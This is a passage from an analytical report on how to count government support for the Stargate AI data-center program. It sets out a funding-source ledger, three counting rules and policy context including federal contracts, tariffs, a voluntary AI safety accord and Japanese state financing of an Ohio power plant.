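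### Washington as a customer

When the Defense Department signed its $200 million contract with OpenAI, it committed only about $2 million. Even the full $200 million, paid in a single year, would have been 1% of the $20 billion in annualized revenue OpenAI expected by the end of 2025. Anthropic had a contract of the same size, according to The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthropic ultimatum on guardrails*.

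Federal civilian agencies were an even smaller source of income at first. In August 2025, OpenAI agreed to provide each of them with ChatGPT for a year for $1. The company presumably hoped they would pay full price later, so this was closer to a marketing cost than a sale.

The classified deal could affect these numbers, but not by enough to change the result of the payment test. Even $1 billion a year from it would be only 5% of the $20 billion.

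The government has more leverage than its spending suggests, because a supply chain label also affects a company's sales to defense contractors. If contractors provide 10% of an AI company's revenue and the Pentagon provides 1%, losing both would cost the company 11 times as much as losing the Pentagon contract alone. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to keep getting federal contracts.

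The government has also sought early access to new models. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release, with classified tests run by the National Security Agency, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). In September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the White House's AI framework because it gave the government "priority access" through a confidential process (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Priority access to a model does not reserve part of a data center for the government. Testing uses some computing, but the company decides where to run everything else.

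Sources disagree about whether the review is really voluntary. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly rules out any power to license models, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported that the White House was also pushing for limits on the two companies' latest models that June. If companies can't refuse in practice, this is real government control, but it restrains the release of models and directs no money or materials into AI.

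### Announcements, tariffs and promises

A presidential announcement can help a project without directing it. It may make local officials more willing to meet a developer and lead investors to expect easier permits. Trump has been open about this kind of help. When OpenAI, Oracle and others signed the pledge on electricity costs in March 2026, he said that data centers "need some PR help", according to BingX's *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge*. By August he and AI investors were campaigning together against the backlash to data centers. *Let data reign* (Basu, 2026) quotes his warning that "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame." He was trying to persuade the public to accept projects that companies already wanted to build.

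Tariff threats have put much more pressure on Japan than on Stargate's American partners. In August 2025 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imported chips but promised to spare companies that were building in the United States. That threat might persuade a chipmaker to open an American factory, but it gives OpenAI little reason to build more data centers, because a tariff would raise the price of the imported hardware they need. The January 2026 chip tariff exempts chips imported for use in American data centers, but it doesn't require companies to import any.

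The September 2026 safety accord is the most formal set of promises AI companies have made to this administration. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as instructions for companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

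Oracle and SoftBank, which own or will own the computers at the seven sites, didn't sign the accord. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump called for more data centers at the event, but the commitments concern how companies control their models. The accord therefore doesn't give the government command over Stargate's construction.

Voluntary promises can lead to legal requirements. In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies made safety commitments to President Biden. Three months later, Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, but the accord he made himself allows for future "laws or regulations".

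A public promise may also become enforceable through consumer law, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

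Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and another of the task force's vice chairs, has been blunter, vowing to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Companies whose contracts he can influence may not feel that their next promises are voluntary.

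### State capitalism or political cover

Some analysts see all this as state capitalism, in which companies stay private but officials steer them with ownership stakes, favors and threats. Intel and MP Materials, a rare earths miner, are good examples outside Stargate. In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, and about two weeks later the government agreed to take roughly 10% of the company. The Defense Department had already become MP Materials' largest shareholder and guaranteed it a minimum price. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. From the left, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the administration of using the same law to "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic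 Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

On this view, Washington doesn't need to give Stargate orders. OpenAI wants permits, electricity and federal contracts, and it has seen what happened to Anthropic, so it has good reason to work out what officials want and offer it before they ask. This kind of influence would be hard to detect from outside, and it could exist even if Stargate fails the command test.

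The rival view is that the companies wanted political cover for plans they already had. They let the president announce the spending and praised his leadership, and in return got publicity and a sympathetic hearing. The work under way at Abilene before Trump took office fits this account well. So does the accord, since the companies gave up little by agreeing to police themselves.

If officials are steering the companies, the companies should change their plans when officials want something else. If the companies mainly want political cover, they should change their public language but keep their plans much the same.

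Stargate's construction looks more like private spending than state mobilization. The companies chose their own sites and suppliers. They also abandoned the joint company that Trump had announced, dropped an expansion at Abilene and fell behind at Lordstown, apparently without any penalty from Washington. A government that had ordered the program would probably have reacted. The case for state capitalism is much stronger for AI models, where officials have sought to change contract terms and limit releases, and have punished a company that refused. It is also stronger in Ohio, where American officials direct Japan's money.

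Even on models, though, the companies make important decisions that some analysts want the government to take over. One is security, which was among Aschenbrenner's main reasons for expecting a government project. On 30 November 2026, nearly two years after the Stargate announcement, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) was still urging Washington to treat the security of the leading labs as a national responsibility and not "a private business decision".

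## Entering Stargate in a tally

An editor can use public documents to defend a figure of zero, $33.3 billion or more than $500 billion for government support of Stargate, depending on what the editor counts. A ledger with separate columns lets readers see that choice and make a different one.

### A ledger to copy

Each row covers one part of a project, with these columns:

- Private money is what companies, banks and shareholders put in.
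- US outlays are federal payments.
- Public risk is what a government would have to cover if a loan or lease failed.
- Forgone tax is what a government would otherwise have collected.
- Foreign state capital is money from another country's government, state lender or sovereign fund.
- State-directed assets are things a government owns or controls, whoever paid for them.

In the tally, a zero means there is good reason to think no money moved, while a blank means an amount exists, or may exist, but nobody has published it. Zeros are easier to justify in the federal columns, because Congress has to provide the money and agencies publish most of their awards. Sovereign funds and private developers have no similar duty to publish their spending.

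The Ohio power plant is the hardest entry to fill in. When the Commerce Department announced it in February 2026, Power Magazine noted that neither the government nor the developer had released the financing structure. Part of it became public in the spring. On 17 April, Japan's state lender, JBIC, agreed to lend about $630 million to Japan Invest 3, an American company JBIC had set up with its own equity. JBIC's *Financing for Natural Gas Generation Project in United States* (2026) puts the total, including loans from private banks, at about $1.885 billion and describes this as the initial investment. That is less than 6% of the announced $33.3 billion.

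A company owned by the Japanese government insures the private banks' share, about $1,255 million. That share therefore belongs under both private money and public risk, with the risk falling on Japan. *JBIC, Commercial Banks to Lend 2.2 B. Dollars for U.S. Investment*, a Jiji Press report, gives the same split for all three projects in the first group, with two-thirds from commercial banks and one-third from JBIC. More loans are to follow as the projects progress.

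If that split held for the full $33.3 billion, JBIC would lend $11.1 billion and the insured banks $22.2 billion. Japan would still bear most of any loss if the insurance covered the banks in full. But it would only partly pass the payment test, because its own loans would cover less than half the cost. JBIC's equity in Japan Invest 3 could raise that share, but the announcement doesn't give the amount.

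The Ohio data center has no official price. The New York Times reported that the build-out could cost as much as $500 billion, according to Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*.

The table gives amounts in billions of dollars, and the last column refers to the largest figure in each row.

| Entry | Private money | US outlays | Public risk | Forgone tax | Foreign state capital | State-directed assets | Date and source |
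|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene (Oracle) | 31.2, estimated | 0 | 0 | | | 0 | November 2026, Epoch AI |
| Milam (SoftBank) | 32.5, projected | 0 | 0 | | | 0 | July 2026, Epoch AI |
| PORTS-Pike, land | | 0 | 0 | | 0 | Leased federal parcels | March 2026, Department of Energy |
| PORTS-Pike, power plant | 1.26 signed | 0 | 1.26 signed (Japan) | | 0.63 signed, up to 33.3 announced | 1.89 signed, 33.3 announced | March 2026, Department of Energy; May 2026, JBIC |
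| PORTS-Pike, data center | Up to 500, reported | 0 | 0 | | | | August 2026, Nelson |

Adding across a row can count the same money twice. The $33.3 billion appears both as money Japan may provide and as an asset the United States may govern, but it would pay for only one power plant.

The blank entries for forgone tax leave out real money. The Abilene site's owners have an 85% waiver of local property taxes, but its value depends on assessments that haven't been made public. Under proposed terms that Pike County published, SB Energy would pay local bodies $300 million, but only if a new port authority exempted construction materials from sales tax. It would pay in three installments, as it financed the first, third and fifth buildings. At Epoch AI's typical costs, everything except the computers would cost about $112 billion. If half of that were taxable materials, the exemption would be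 worth $3.2 billion at the state's 5.75% rate. Recording only the $300 million would show the deal as a source of public income and omit the tax break.

### Three counting rules

Under an outlays-only rule, an editor adds up what the federal government has paid. Under an exposure rule, the editor also adds loans and guarantees on which the government could lose money, and assets it governs. Under an endorsement rule, the editor counts everything a government announced or praised, at the announced amount.

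| Rule | Stargate without the Ohio plant | With the Ohio plant |
|---|---|---|
| Outlays only | $0 | $0 |
| Exposure | $0 to $0.1 billion | $1.9 billion signed, $33.3 billion announced |
| Endorsement | $500 billion | $533.3 billion |

The $0.1 billion is a generous estimate of Abilene's share of the federal loan to AEP Texas, about 3%, or $95 million. The exposure rule excludes forgone tax, but counting the federal write-off on Oracle's hardware for OpenAI would add only about $3.5 billion.

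The Ohio plant adds nothing to the outlays-only total, because the money comes from Japan. But it accounts for almost all of the exposure total, which assumes that Washington will govern the plant. If SB Energy turns out to own and control the turbines, the American entry shrinks to a claim on whatever cash they produce. For Japan's government, the outlays-only rule gives at most $0.63 billion from the signed loan, plus any equity JBIC has paid in, and the exposure rule gives about $1.9 billion.

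The endorsement rule doesn't clearly limit what to count. The Energy Department also announced the Ohio data center, so adding its reported cost would bring the total to more than $1 trillion. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told Trump that Meta would spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A microphone then picked him up telling Trump he hadn't been sure which number the President wanted. Including Meta's figure would bring the total to more than $1.6 trillion, with much of the increase depending on which executives attended the dinner.

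The outlays-only rule is right for checking Aschenbrenner's forecast that Congress will provide trillions of dollars, and the exposure rule suits forecasts of gradual government control. Neither counts an order that costs the government nothing, so the tally must also report the result of the command test beside the total.

### How big the mistake would be

Spread over four years, Stargate's $500 billion pledge is $125 billion a year, or about 0.4% of US GDP, a share Epoch AI put at about $122 billion in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* found that the atomic bomb project and the moon program each peaked at 0.4% of GDP. Entering the pledge as federal spending would therefore add a nonexistent federal program to the tally, one that matched their peak share of GDP for four years.

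The comparison looks similar as a share of the federal budget. The Manhattan Project took 1% of federal outlays in its peak year, and Apollo took 2.2% in its peak year. The government spent about $7 trillion in fiscal 2025, so $125 billion would have been about 1.8% of that.

Epoch AI uses a higher figure for the space program, 0.8% of GDP or about $244 billion a year today, partly because it counts all of NASA. According to the Congressional Research Service, Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966. Those amounts would put NASA as a whole at 0.6% of GDP, so the broader definition explains only part of the gap.

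The opposite mistake, filing the entire Ohio campus under private spending, can also be large. It would hide a state-directed investment in the power plant, which has an announced cost of about $33 billion. That is almost exactly what the Manhattan Project cost in today's dollars, since the Congressional Research Service puts its total at $22 billion in 2008 dollars and prices have risen by roughly half since then. The American economy was far smaller in the 1940s, though, so the bomb took a much greater share of it. Spread over five years, the plant would cost about 0.02% of current US output a year.

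Epoch AI also estimated what a national AI project could do with such money. By pooling American AI hardware, it could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. A simplified version of the calculation shows what $125 billion a year would buy over three years. It assumes that:

- 80% of the money goes on hardware
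- a dollar buys 22 billion operations per second in the first year and 30% more each year after that
- the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds
- the chips do useful work 40% of the time
- a less precise number format doubles their speed

hardware spending, in first-year terms = 0.8 × $125 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) = $399 billion

operations = 399 billion × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 6 × 10²⁸

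That is nearly 3,000 times GPT-4's total. OpenAI decides what to train on the computers it rents, but a reader who mistook Stargate for a federal program might conclude that Washington could order a training run of that size.

Money matters less in Epoch AI's analysis than it first appears. By extending the trend in Nvidia's sales, Epoch AI projected hardware spending of around $230 billion a year in the United States without a national project. A government could add consolidation. Pooling the country's computers would give the largest project four to five times as much computing, and would probably bring progress in scale forward by about a year. Stargate doesn't do this, since Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic all keep their own capacity. Of the three features Epoch AI associates with a Manhattan Project for AI, Stargate has the scale but not the government initiation or the consolidation.

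Scale has also become a poor sign of state involvement. The largest technology companies are spending about 2% of US GDP on computing clusters in 2026, five times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. Roeloffs, in *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP*, puts China's spending on data centers at about 0.4% of its GDP. If a tally recorded Stargate as public money, the US government alone would appear to spend as large a share of GDP on data centers as China's public and private sectors combined.

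### What would have happened anyway

Even if a tally records the money correctly, it doesn't show how much of that money the government caused to be spent. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the White House announcement, so the evidence has to come from what was already under way before it and from companies that had no such announcement.

Abilene was under construction eight months before the announcement. At 1.2 gigawatts, it is about an eighth of the capacity planned at the seven sites. If cost is proportional to capacity, the announcement could have caused at most seven-eighths of the pledged spending, or about $109 billion a year. That maximum, equal to 0.36% of US output, assumes that none of the other six sites would have gone ahead without Trump. If a tenth of that spending depended on him, he would have added about $11 billion a year.

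When OpenAI dropped its Abilene expansion, Microsoft took the adjacent site, so the developer didn't need the Stargate name to find a tenant there. Other Stargate sites may be harder to fill, but when companies are competing for space, a canceled lease can change who uses a data center without changing how many get built.

Stargate's rivals were spending heavily without a presidential announcement. On 3 January 2025, Microsoft wrote that it was on track to invest about $80 billion in AI data centers that fiscal year. Within three weeks of the Stargate event, Meta had told investors it planned to spend $60 to $65 billion in 2025, Alphabet about $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion. The four plans add up to roughly $320 billion, more than two and a half times the yearly average of the Stargate pledge. They include offices, warehouses and projects abroad, so not all of that money is comparable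 to Stargate's.

This comparison can test only whether Stargate got something its rivals didn't. Federal tax and grid policies apply to all of these companies, so any effect they have appears on both sides. The companies also react to each other. If the announcement frightened rivals into spending more, it had a larger effect than the comparison suggests. If OpenAI's partners bought chips and turbines that rivals would have used, the national gain was smaller. The available evidence is not good enough to separate these effects.

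The announcement may also have sped up planned sites instead of creating new ones. If it moved all six later sites up by six months, it would have added about 4.2 gigawatt-years of computing (8.4 gigawatts for half a year) but no permanent capacity. That gain can go in a note to the ledger, but only with evidence of the original schedule.

The case for government influence is stronger in Ohio. E&E News' *Trump says Japan will invest $36B in US energy projects* quotes Trump saying that projects on this scale "could not be done without one very special word, TARIFFS". He had a political reason to say so, but Japan did promise the money to get a lower tariff, so the financing was probably additional, though the plant's electricity may not be. Kowalski, writing for the energy news site Canary Media, reports that critics question whether the plant will come online at all, so an editor should leave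 its gigawatts blank until it runs.

### How other lists handle large pledges

Stanford University's AI Index, a widely used annual report, shows how easily a private pledge can be counted as government investment. Its 2025 edition's examples of government investment in AI included €109 billion from France, $2.4 billion from Canada and $1.25 billion from India. The list left out Stargate, although President Emmanuel Macron had presented the French figure as France's equivalent of Stargate.

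Most of the French money was to come from outside the French state. The United Arab Emirates offered €30 to €50 billion for a data center campus, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield offered €20 billion. Foreign state capital would be 28% to 46% of the total, and most of the rest would be private. Canada's money, by contrast, came from the federal budget. Ranking governments by the list would put France more than 40 times ahead of Canada, mainly because the two figures measure different things.

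The AI Index also estimates public spending from government contracts and grants. That method is close to the outlays-only rule and would leave out Stargate and nearly all of the French pledge. It would also miss loan guarantees, so a government with a low figure in contract records may still be involved in the industry.

Forecasting questions need stricter definitions because people win or lose on the result. Manifold's prediction market question *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, which originated with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, requires a single project. A government could qualify by investing $10 billion in a new lab, nationalizing an existing lab worth more than that, or forcing several smaller labs to merge. Spreading $10 billion across many academic grants would not count.

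By that standard Stargate doesn't qualify, because the government has not invested in a lab, taken one over or forced a merger. The Ohio power plant comes closer because it is a single government-directed project costing well over $10 billion. But it would make electricity for a private company's data center, and the money is Japanese. Counting such cases would require a different question, such as one about state-directed spending on AI infrastructure.

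With a column for each source of funds, *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* could also have kept Stargate on its list of sovereign programs without attributing the $500 billion to the US government.

### Common mistakes

The most common errors come from figures that look alike or that change quickly.

- Several unrelated totals are close to $500 billion. They include the January 2025 pledge, the reported cost of the Ohio campus and Japan's $550 billion commitment under the trade deal. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* adds another, roughly $600 billion of its computing equipment for OpenAI through 2030 if the company extends its support in Ohio. That figure overlaps with both the pledge and the campus.
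- The Ohio plant is not a $36 billion project. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026) uses that number for the first three Japanese investments together, and $2.7 billion of it is for an oil export terminal and a synthetic diamond factory. The figure of more than $100 billion that Marshall and Camacho report covers energy projects in several states.
- Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee is private risk, and early reports put it much higher. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia had considered about $250 billion and had cut the figure to less than $120 billion three days before signing. An editor who copied the earlier number and never went back would have more than twice the final amount.
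- Old cleanup costs are not AI spending. Reuters (2026) notes that the United States has spent billions of dollars decontaminating the Ohio uranium plant, but it would have had to deal with the contamination anyway. Only federal money that speeds up the work for the data center belongs in the ledger.
- "On federal land" describes only part of the project. Like the data center, the power plant is to use private land as well, with about 2,000 acres in all according to JBIC.

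Adding contracts to construction costs is another frequent error, and a ledger that records only the cost of building avoids it.

### Events that should change the entry

Four kinds of federal action would change the entry, and each affects it differently.

| Event | Change to the amounts | Change to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Federal equity | Cash paid goes under US outlays, the value of the stake under state-directed assets | Control depends on the rights attached to the shares |
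| Loan guarantee | The full guaranteed amount goes under public risk, and the budget cost in a note | Who bears the loss: pass if it covers most of the possible loss |
| Priority order | None, unless the government also pays | Who commands: pass for the part of the project it covers |
| Reserved computing | Payments go under US outlays, reserved capacity under state-directed assets | Who pays: pass above half the computing. Who commands: depends on whether the company could refuse |

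A federal stake in OpenAI would belong in a row for the company. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 10% stake would be worth about $85 billion. Federal outlays would rise by that amount if the Treasury bought the shares, but stay at zero if OpenAI donated them. Neither deal would make Abilene or Milam a federal asset, because OpenAI only rents there. A stake in SB Energy would matter more for Milam and Ohio, where SB Energy owns the buildings.

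A guarantee could change the totals fastest. If the government took over Nvidia's commitment in Ohio, public risk would rise by $105 billion in a day, though no construction workers or chips would have moved. The exposure total, including the power plant, would reach $138.3 billion. The editor would still need evidence that the project would have stalled without the guarantee before calling it state mobilization.

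A priority order for turbines or transformers would be easy to miss because its dollar value in the ledger could be zero. The entry should name the equipment, the customer who had to wait and the length of the delay. Those details also help in judging additionality, since delivering a turbine to Ohio six months early may delay another data center by six months.

The government has come closer to announcing reserved computing than any of the other events. In March 2026 the Department of Energy wrote that the Ohio data center "could have dedicated support" for research on fusion, quantum computing and national security. This describes only a possibility, and OpenAI's description of the lease five months later mentions no reserved share. If the department reserved 5% of the 8 gigawatts, it would have 400 megawatts, a little less than the capacity of one of the 17 planned buildings. At Epoch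 AI's typical cost, that would be worth about $17.6 billion. The department would be an ordinary customer if it paid the market price. A condition in the land lease requiring SB Energy to provide the computing would be partial evidence of command, and a binding order would pass the test.

The entry's state-directed amount should fall if the plant's ownership documents give SB Energy control, if either government ends the trade memorandum, or if the developers stop at the first 2 gigawatts, which would cost about $7 billion. New loans from JBIC would raise the signed amount but not the announced amount.

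Each change needs a new dated row, and the old row should stay as it was. If Congress guaranteed OpenAI's leases in 2027, the January 2025 row should still show zero public risk, because investors had no such promise when they paid for Abilene.
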